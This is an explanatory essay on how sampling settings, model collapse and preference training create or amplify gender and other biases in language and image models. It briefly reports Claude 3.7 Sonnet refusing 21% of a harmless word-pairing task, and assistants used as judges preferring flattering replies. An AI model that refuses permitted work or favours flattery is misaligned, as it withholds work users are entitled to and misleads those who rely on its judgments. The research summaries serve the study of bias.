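|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 88% | 12% |
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 72% | 28% |

Many programs also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to *p*, and discards the rest. With *p* at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the program keeps both pronouns, because "he" accounts for only 80%. But if it first applies a temperature of 0.5, "he" rises to 94%, which exceeds *p*, so the program discards "she".

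Developers have a good reason for these settings. If 1% of the probability at each step goes to tokens that would spoil the text, a passage of 200 tokens has only a 13% chance of avoiding them all. Truncation removes those tokens, but also ones that would introduce unusual people and opinions.

A low temperature favours the most likely token, which may not belong to the most likely group. Suppose a model starts a story by naming an engineer, and gives "Sarah" a probability of 15% and each of 17 men's names 5%. The engineer is a woman in 15% of the stories at a temperature of 1, in 35% at 0.5, and in all of them if the model always picks the most likely name. Sampling settings alone could therefore reverse the result of a study that infers a character's gender from the name.

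Experiments on real models have also given mixed results. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama-70b's bias score from 28.5% to 65.2% but lowered codechat-bison's to 19.4%. A low temperature makes the most likely answer more common, including when post-training has made that answer the unbiased one. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of bias in a Nepali context, also found that agreement with biased statements rose when top-p allowed more unlikely tokens.

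Raising the temperature does little to reduce a strong preference. A model that assigns a 99% probability to one of two options will still pick it about 96% of the time at a temperature of 1.5. *B-score* (2025) reports that GPT-4o favoured the number 7 and Joe Biden at every temperature from 0 to 1.5. *FAIRGAMER* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 improved a fairness score for DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 5% at most.

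### When the sampler also chooses the order

The clearest evidence that sampling can create a skew comes from diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, write stories about people in 60 occupations. They also recorded the probability each model assigned to a female character before it wrote anything. For a story about a manager, LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to a woman, but only 21% of the managers in the stories it wrote with its default sampler were women.

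LLaDA's default sampler draws a token for every blank, keeps the ones with the highest probabilities, and blanks out the others again. Where "he" is more likely than "she", the sampler blanks out "she" more often than "he" and draws again, which gives it another chance to produce "he". Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely option by about 2.3, enough to reduce the other option's probability from 40% to 22%.

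That rule favours the majority, so it can't explain why managers switched from mostly women to mostly men. The order in which the sampler fills the blanks seems to matter too. When it fills in the most probable words first, the story tends to acquire details that suit a man before any pronoun appears. For occupations where LLaDA was about evenly split, the share of men was 55% when the sampler filled one blank per step and 80% when it filled four, a setting people use to save time. Choosing the pronoun before the rest of the story brought both models within 1.4 percentage points of an even split.

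Most language models generate text from left to right and don't have this problem. Che and colleagues also tested one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, and greedy choice raised its share of women only from 78.6% to 81.7%. These figures are averages over all the occupations, so changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

### Amplification or an unfair comparison

Che and colleagues compared the output with the model's own probabilities. To test whether a model amplifies patterns in its training data, researchers have to choose which part of that data to compare the output with, and a poor choice can make a model seem to exaggerate a pattern that it reproduced accurately.

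Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this on Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures were public. They had it draw 62 occupations from four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", 500 times each. For comparison, they took 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions mentioned the job. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

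$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

If 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women but only 10% of those the model draws are, women's share has gone from 25 points below an even split to 40 points below, an amplification of 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points, excluding those where the majority sex changed.

But about 60% of the captions stated the person's sex, and the prompts never did. People mostly mention sex when it is unexpected, as in "female plumber". Captions stated it for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. Pictures with neutral captions therefore show a smaller share of women than the whole collection, and neutral prompts resemble those captions. If 10% of the engineers in pictures with neutral captions are women, a model that draws women 10% of the time has not amplified the bias in those pictures. The captions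 also differed from the prompts in other ways. For example, a "president" in a caption might run a company or a local business association, while the model drew heads of state.

Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in several ways:

| Training pictures compared with the output | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the job | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state the person's sex | 8.66 |
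| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Any caption, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the amplification, because many of those captions told the model which sex to draw. For captions that didn't, the figure was 2.05. About two-thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from the comparison, and the rest may be real or may reflect differences that the team didn't remove. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the model, but in either case the model draws few women when a user types "an engineer".

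### Guidance in image generators

Image generators have a setting that works much like a low temperature. At each step, the program predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the user's prompt and once with a blank prompt, and then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes pictures fit the prompt better but reduces their variety. Roughly speaking, it aims for pictures *x* in proportion to

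$$p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^w$$

where *y* is the prompt and *w* is the guidance scale. At a scale of 1, this is the distribution the model learned. Suppose that a blank prompt produces men and women equally often, that "an engineer" produces 80% men, and that nothing else about the picture matters. A scale of 2 then produces 94% men, the same as a temperature of 0.5.

Without guidance, image models stay close to their data. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on celebrity faces and on fashion pictures, without prompts. For clear-cut attributes, the frequencies in the output differed from those in the data by less than one percentage point on average. Attributes that are a matter of degree differed by three to five points, but those figures depend heavily on the threshold the classifier uses to label the pictures.

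Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained a model on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. With low guidance and fewer steps, the model's pictures were less skewed than the training set, and with high guidance they were more skewed. Whether a diffusion model amplifies bias therefore depends on its sampling settings.

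Guidance amplifies male and female majorities unequally. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations and four wordings of the prompt. In FLUX.2, more guidance increased the majority sex's share in 96% of cases where most real workers are men, but in only 40% where most are women. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the blank prompt, which seems to favour women, so that exaggerating the difference from it pushes pictures towards men. When they shifted the blank prompt towards men, the gap between male and female amplification shrank from 8.2 points to 4.7 in FLUX.2 and from 3.8 to 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3. The blank prompt therefore appears to explain much of the asymmetry, though not all of it in FLUX.2.

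### Measuring lost variety by compression

If sampling favours common patterns, model text should be more repetitive than human text, and repetitive text takes up less space when compressed. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compared human and model text using the compression program gzip. They took texts of about 480 words from a collection in which people and six models had continued the same passages.

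The model texts could be compressed more than the human texts, a sign of more repetition, even though people and models varied their word choices about equally. GPT-4o and its smaller version used a varied vocabulary but produced the most compressible text, so the repetition must lie in how they arranged words. After about 20 sentences, model text kept getting more compressible, while human text levelled off.

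Hadad and colleagues found a similar difference in compressibility between 9,279 Wikipedia articles and their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which an AI model has rewritten many of Wikipedia's pages. The difference disappeared on social media, where posts from Moltbook, a site where AI agents talk to one another, were if anything slightly less compressible than Reddit posts of the same length. Short posts contain little repetition for gzip to compress, and the agents' instructions may have encouraged a casual style.

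Because the study used existing texts, it can't separate the effects of sampling and training. Preference training can also reduce variety, but it can't be the only cause, since text from the Llama base models was also more compressible than human writing, and text from their instruction-trained versions was closer to human writing. Gzip compression also doesn't measure bias. A story about a woman engineer compresses to about the same size as one about a man, and a thousand stories can all feature men without any of them being repetitive.

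In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) had 12 models each answer about 5,000 prompts 50 times. A model's answers to the same prompt shared more wording with one another than different people's answers did. Ten of the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which would account for some of this similarity. The comparison is rough, because the human texts came from only 15 essay prompts.

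### When generated text becomes training text

People publish what models write, crawlers collect it, and new models train on it. If each model trained only on text that the previous one had written at a temperature of 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 for "he" over "she" would rise to 16 to 1, then 256 to 1, then 65,536 to 1.

A temperature of 1 would keep the share of "he" at 80% on average, but rare patterns would still disappear by chance. A phrase that occurs in one sentence out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences. A model that trains only on that sample can't learn the phrase, and neither can later models trained on its output. Shumailov et al. (2024) call this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare cases vanish early on, and eventually the output has little variety and barely resembles the original text.

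In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and trained the next model on the continuations. Later models were worse at predicting the real articles. They increasingly wrote text that the first model would have found likely, along with some strange passages that it would never have produced. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most likely passage as a whole and so reduces variety much as always picking the most likely next word does. Some of the decline may therefore come from beam search rather than from training on generated text.

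The main objection is that developers don't throw away human writing. When Shumailov and colleagues kept just 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, had already derived a limit for bias in this situation. Suppose each round adds *m* human examples and *k* generated ones, and each new model is at most δ more biased than the data it trained on. The total increase in bias then never exceeds

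$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If δ is two percentage points and half of the new examples are human, the bias can grow by at most four points, no matter how many rounds there are. If only a tenth are human, the limit is 20 points. These limits assume that the new human examples are no more biased than the old ones, which may not hold if people start to write like the models they use. Sampling affects δ. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable women in hospital clothes are nurses and the rest are doctors. A model that always picks the more likely label calls them all nurses, while one that picks labels at random in proportion to their probability keeps the original share. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments with generated text, toxicity and repetition grew more under beam search than under random sampling.

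Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured gender bias over five rounds. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions, then on biographies it had generated at a temperature of 0.9. It either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography or wrote a new one after seeing three real examples. In some runs the same model kept training, and in others each round started again from an earlier copy. The table gives a score for how unequally the model recognised the professions of men and women:

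| Round | Same model, real openings | Same model, real examples | Fresh start, real openings | Fresh start, real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in the first round of every run, while scores on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, hardly changed or fell by less than two points. In one run the gap later narrowed as the model became worse at recognising professions at all. On the gender pairs from CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose at first but showed no steady trend. The results suggest that bias, as measured by the gap, grows in a very small model, but they are weak evidence about other measures or larger models.

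A developer could easily miss the change. In the run with the largest increase, the model got steadily better at predicting its training text, because generated biographies are more predictable than real ones.

Bias may also settle at some level instead of growing indefinitely. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemma 2 2B produced three successive generations of training examples. The bias moved towards the model's own level regardless of how biased the starting examples were, so if human writing is more biased than the model, generated text could dilute that bias.

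## What post-training changes and what it leaves

Post-training changes a model's probabilities, whereas a sampling rule only selects from them. It usually has two stages. In the first, developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to predict the next token in the replies. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model still moves towards the frequencies in its training text, but that text is now a small collection the developers chose. If half the engineers in the stories in these replies are women, the model moves towards an even split when it writes similar stories.

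In the second stage, raters follow the developer's written guidelines to choose the better of two replies (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*). A reward model then learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a single score. If two replies score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the estimated chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁−*r*₂)). The developer trains the original model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

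The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one, the same quantity that measured a model's distance from its text in pretraining. Without it, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the probabilities that best balance reward against penalty:

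$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a higher β means a weaker penalty. Actual training only approximates this result.

Take a model that writes about a male engineer 80% of the time and a female one 20% of the time. Suppose the stories are otherwise equal, and the reward model has learned exactly how often raters prefer the story about the woman. This is her share of the stories after training:

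| Raters who prefer the woman's story | Difference in reward | Her share if β = 1 | Her share if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 27% | 36% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 69% | 95% |

If raters prefer the woman's story four times out of five, training cancels the skew at one setting of the penalty and reverses it at another. If they have no preference, her share stays at 20% however hard the developer trains for clarity or politeness, because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Preference training therefore doesn't change a skew that raters don't notice and that is unrelated to the qualities they reward.

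A general preference for women would also keep occupations in the same order by share of women. If women are 10%, 50% and 90% of a model's characters in three jobs, multiplying the odds that a character is a woman by four raises those shares to 31%, 80% and 97%. This could explain why the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote so many women, yet still wrote a higher share of them in stereotypically female jobs. The developers haven't published the rewards needed to confirm this.

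### Raters, guidelines and reward models

Developers write the guidelines and raters interpret them, so the tastes of both affect which replies win. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a preference dataset used for many open reward models. When only one of the two replies had a structure such as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

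The team tested how such modest preferences affect models by rewriting replies so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, then having people and models choose between them. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. Across five features, their choices contradicted the majority of three human judges 39.4% of the time. Reward models disagreed with people least about lists (around 15%) and most about jargon and vagueness (over 50%). The preference for lists therefore seems to come largely from people, whereas the reward models greatly exaggerated the preference for jargon. Training the reward models on extra pairs in which the wordy or vague version loses cut the overall disagreement to 32.5%.

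Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three assistants as judges, because developers sometimes use a model in place of human raters. The assistants preferred flattering replies about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time.

Christian and colleagues looked for less obvious preferences in ten open reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model ranked "homosexuals" second from last among about 128,000 tokens, below a word for sexual violence and nearly all the fragments of computer code. The researchers suspect that minority groups are mentioned disproportionately in the unsafe replies that raters rejected in the preference data. If so, the reward model learned to give low scores to any mention of a group through training meant to stop abuse of that group.

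Reward models also take some of their preferences from pretraining, because developers build them from existing language models. In the 2026 study, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored "love" highest and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest. The ten highest-scoring tokens of the Gemma-based models included, on average, five words about relationships and none about individual achievement. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The pretrained Gemma and Llama models differed in the same direction, and the difference persisted when the team trained its own reward models on identical data. Pretraining text can therefore affect an assistant through both the model that developers are training and the reward model that scores its replies.

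### How preference training reduces variety

Preference training makes a model's replies more alike even when the reward model's scores are sensible. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely replies and one of them scores five points higher than the rest. With the KL penalty weight β set to 1, that reply's probability rises from 1% to 60%.

A preference for the familiar would make this worse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour typical-sounding text over equally good alternatives. Suppose the reward contains a term *a* log π_old(*y*|*x*), which is higher for replies that the old model found likely, and call the rest of the reward *r*′. Then

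$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)^{1+a\beta}\,e^{\beta r'(x,y)}$$

Sampling at a low temperature also raises probabilities to a power. If *a*β is 1, an 80/20 split between male and female engineers becomes 94/6, as it would at a temperature of 0.5, even though no rater has expressed a view about engineers. Raising the temperature may not undo the change, because temperature acts on one token at a time, while the training acts on whole replies.

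The ten reward models provide some support for this theory. More common English words got higher scores in all ten when the question was about the "best thing ever", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words tend to be common, which accounts for part of the effect. When Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect appeared in two models for "best thing ever", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A word's frequency in English is also only a rough guide to how likely it is as a reply to a particular question.

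### Stereotypes that direct questions miss

Post-training seems to remove much open prejudice. In the published version of their study of group favouritism, which covered 77 models, Hu and colleagues found praise for "us" and hostility to "them" in nearly all base models but in only some post-trained models. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 questions from BBQ that didn't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough. GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

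In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues tested models for bias indirectly, by showing them statements in African American Language and in standard American English and asking about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American Language with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback had made the models' direct statements about Black people more favourable but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

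Bai and colleagues built a more general test from the Implicit Association Test. They gave a model a list of words and two groups, and told it to write one of the groups after each word. If *a* and *b* are the groups, and *A* and *B* are the words that stereotypes link with each, the score is

$$\frac{N(a,A)}{N(a,A)+N(a,B)}+\frac{N(b,B)}{N(b,A)+N(b,B)}-1$$

where *N*(*a*, *A*) is how many words from *A* the model assigned to group *a*. GPT-4 assigned eight pleasant words to "white" and eight unpleasant ones to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1. In a test on school subjects, it gave girls five of the seven arts subjects and boys five of the seven sciences, for a score of 0.43.

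The team tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19, most strongly for race. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. Over 33,600 prompts, the average score was about 0.42 standard deviations above zero, calculated from the published test statistic.

The associations also affected the models' decisions. For example, a model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then recommended which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The average bias in these decisions was about 0.22 standard deviations. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. It was less biased when it considered one person at a time.

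Preference training could easily leave in place biases that appear only across many replies. A rater can reject a reply that insults women, but has little reason to reject a single reply that assigns Julia to a wedding workshop.

It is less certain how much the association scores reveal about behaviour. The instructions make the model choose between two groups, so a model that only completes a familiar stereotype scores as badly as one that would act on it. Bai and colleagues found that when GPT-4's association score was one unit higher, the odds of a biased decision were 2.7 times as high. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it may only have matched its second answer to its first. The study also didn't test any base models, so it can't show how much bias post-training had already removed.

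Other researchers have found the same gap between direct and indirect questions. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), models showed no bias when asked directly, but usually paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". Asking a model to check its own answers has had mixed results. GPT-4 mostly failed to identify the bias when Bai and colleagues had it review its answers, but *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT identified the bias in its associations when prompted to reconsider them.

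Models sometimes show less bias on tests of implicit bias when they reason before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found reductions of up to 91% in some settings, but the effect depended on the model and the topic. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of ten models on medical topics, found no significant reduction.

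Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, told five models to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse. They then gave the models one name at a time and counted the reasoning tokens each used before answering. They ran ten such tests, including ones that paired race or flowers with pleasant words. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. The difference was significant in nine of the ten tests, with effect sizes from 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. For DeepSeek-R1, it was significant in eight, with effect sizes from 0.12 to 0.72.

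Extra tokens don't necessarily indicate prejudice. The models may have used them because the instruction was unusual. All five also used more tokens when told to pair insects with pleasant words, and McCoy and colleagues had found that o1 generally reasoned for longer when the right answer was unlikely text.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on race and gender, using more tokens when the instruction followed the stereotype. It also refused 21% of requests, and 84% of those refusals came when the instruction followed the stereotype. o3-mini refused 6% of requests, and 85% of those refusals came when the instruction went against the stereotype. Lee and Lai attribute these differences to the developers' safety training, which is plausible, but they didn't test the models before that training.

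### Stories about talking animals

Post-training may also produce a skew that nobody intended. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which a talking animal says "I must go to the river" or names another place. They varied the animal, the place and the temperature, collected 23,800 stories, and classified the characters by pronoun. For comparison, they used 1,327 continuations of the river story by readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine. The last column leaves out characters without a male or female pronoun:

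| | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

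Walsh (2025) reports in *Animal characters* that male animals were twice as common as female ones in about 300 popular picture books, so females were about a third of the gendered animals. They were about a quarter in the readers' stories and a twentieth in the models'. The models used "they" for an animal only twice in all, while people did so in about 3% of their stories (University of Washington, 2026).

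The study's headline finding, that models were six times less likely than people to write a female character, compares models' stories set in four places with people's stories set only at a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of characters were female and 31.6% were male, so the models wrote fewer males than people did and far fewer females.

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers encourage neutral wording to avoid bias, and that this removed the few female characters but left many males. This explanation fits most of the models, but they tested no base models, so it remains a guess. OLMo 3's wording was the most neutral, yet the balance between its male and female characters was close to that in people's writing. Neutral wording alone therefore doesn't explain why the other models wrote so few female characters.

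The result is odd given how many women appear in stories about people at work. Developers may have corrected the well-known tendency to make engineers male in a way that didn't affect stories about bears.

### How far character training carries

Anthropic has studied when such training does extend to new situations. It trains Claude partly on a constitution, a written statement of how the model should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is a different task from acting in the dilemma itself. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test raised the test score, but the model did no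 better in separate audits.

Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts concern conduct more than stereotypes, but they suggest that a developer who corrects one kind of story shouldn't expect other kinds to improve as well, and that a better score on a bias test may reflect training on similar questions.

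### Probabilities of success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared base models with the assistants built from them. They described 60 uncertain situations, such as someone taking an exam, and asked for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. Their score is

$$\text{Skew}=P(\text{success})-\big(100-P(\text{failure})\big)$$

A positive score is called optimism. Of 16 assistants, 14 scored between +4.2 and +16.6. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), though the company's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

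The score adds the probabilities a model gives to success and to failure, then subtracts 100, so it doesn't measure optimism. A model that gives a candidate a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing scores +20 without favouring either outcome. One that always gives success 90% and failure 10% scores zero. GPT-5.4-mini, at +13.1, gave success 57% on average and failure 56%, while Sonnet gave them 43% and 49%. A positive score means that a model gives too much probability overall to the outcomes it is asked about, and a negative score means too little.

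The comparison is still useful, because each assistant shares its pretraining with its base model:

| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 |

Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen models tested and raised it in all four Llama models. Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, so their figures are less precise. Even so, the opposite shifts are good evidence that the developers' post-training, and not just the pretraining text, affects how models judge probabilities.

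### Whose opinions an assistant expresses

Later training can also change whose views a model expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of different social groups. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, a group that resembled the raters OpenAI had described.

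In a study by Bladon and Bent, Alibaba's Qwen sided strongly with China in imaginary disputes only after post-training. The comparison can't show whether the change came from the raters, the example replies or a deliberate policy. Developers steer some answers on purpose, and outsiders usually can't distinguish this from an unintended effect of the preference data unless the company publishes its guidelines.

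### Separating the two sources

A base model and its assistant share the same pretraining text, so any difference between them comes from later training. The reverse test gives different base models the same later training, as in the experiments with love and freedom. Itzhak and colleagues combined both tests by swapping instruction datasets between base models, and found that the resulting cognitive biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data.

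When a model's probabilities are available, researchers can also calculate what later training rewarded. Rearranging the formula for preference training gives

$$\beta\,r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) is the same for every reply to a prompt. If the share of women among a model's engineers rises from 20% to 50%, the logarithm is 0.92 for women and −0.47 for men. The difference, 1.39, is the extra reward in the earlier table. It describes the total effect of the training, whether or not anyone meant to reward women.

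The same calculation works for any two models. Christian and colleagues used it to find the reward that would turn a small Gemma assistant into a Llama one, giving more weight to tokens that either model was likely to produce. When they ranked 85,517 tokens by this reward, "Freedom" came first and "Love" second from last.

Stereotypes about race and gender seem to come mainly from the pretraining text, since they appear early in pretraining. In the small models that Yahia and colleagues examined, they also kept much the same internal form afterwards. Qwen's tendency to side with China in those disputes comes mostly from later training, and the tendency to write lists probably does too. Refusal to endorse a stereotype also comes largely from later training, even when the underlying association comes from the pretraining text.

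The female animals could be missing because of pretraining or post-training. OLMo 3's base model is public, so running the same stories on it would show whether they were already missing before post-training, at least for that model.

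## How human speech differs from next-token generation

Training and sampling both work on token probabilities, but a person who writes "the engineer said that she would be late" usually starts with a particular engineer in mind and a colleague who needs to know about the delay.

### From a goal to a sentence

The psycholinguist Willem Levelt gave an influential account of how people turn thoughts into speech in his 1989 book *Speaking*. Stone and Stojnić (2026) summarise models of this kind in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. The speaker first forms a message that isn't yet in words. If the message includes the concept of a dog, that concept activates the entry for "dog" in the speaker's mental dictionary, and some of the activation spreads to related entries such as "bark" and "cat". The speaker selects the most active entry, fits the word into the grammar of the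 sentence, works out its sounds and moves the mouth to produce them. In Levelt's account, speakers also monitor what they are saying, sometimes before they say it aloud, and interrupt themselves to correct mistakes.

Slips of the tongue can happen at different stages of producing speech. Someone who says "cat" for "dog" has picked the wrong word, while someone who says "fig beet" for "big feet" has picked the right words but swapped their first sounds.

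| | A person | A base model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Wants something, such as to warn a colleague | Receives some text |
| Content | Forms a message before finding the words | Computes internal numbers from the text so far |
| Choice of words | The most active dictionary entry wins | A sampling rule picks a token from the probabilities |
| Checking | Compares the words with the message and may start again | Adds the token to the text and repeats |
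| Afterwards | May have to explain, apologise or pay damages | Continues whatever text comes next |

Word associations influence both human speech and next-token generation. After "engineer", a speaker may think of "he" faster than "she". But if the speaker is talking about Maria, "he" conflicts with the message, and the speaker has a good chance of noticing. A base model can also use the name "Maria" as a clue, but when the text gives no clue to the engineer's sex, there is no particular engineer whose sex the model could get wrong.

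People often speak less deliberately than the table suggests. Stone and Stojnić stress that choosing words is mostly unconscious, automatic and prone to error. People also blurt things out. A speaker who shares a prejudice won't notice a conflict between the prejudiced word and the message.

### One slur, written for different reasons

Suppose a landlord in the 1930s paints a sign that says "No", followed by a slur for an ethnic group, to keep members of that group out. Ninety years later, a historian quotes the sign in a book about housing discrimination. A stranger posts the same words under a family's photograph to frighten the family, and a member of the group prints the words on a T-shirt to mock the landlord.

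The historian may have considered replacing some letters with dashes, decided that readers needed to see the word, and prepared to defend that choice. The training loss takes none of this into account. If a model gives the slur a probability of one in eight after "No", the penalty is 3 bits in every one of these documents, and training makes the slur more probable in similar contexts. But the book will probably also give a date and a source, while the comments under the photograph may contain more abuse. A model can use these traces of the writer's purpose where they help it predict the text.

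A decision to say nothing leaves no trace in the text. Suppose an insult occurs to 100 people who see a photograph. Sixty write nothing, 30 write something kind and 10 post the insult. Insults then make up a quarter of the comments, although only a tenth of the people chose to post one.

Filtering pages with a word list, as was done for the C4 collection, can't separate the writers' purposes either. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) points out that such filtering also removes pages on which people reclaim a slur or describe their own group favourably. It would remove the historian's page too if the slur were on the list.

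### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression, such as "Open the window!", and *i* is a communicative intention, the effect a speaker is trying to have on an audience by saying it. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. The training text contains only expressions, so they conclude that a model can't learn how expressions pair with intentions.

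Bender and Koller illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to messages with similar wording, and A is satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "sticks" with actual bears and sticks. When Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

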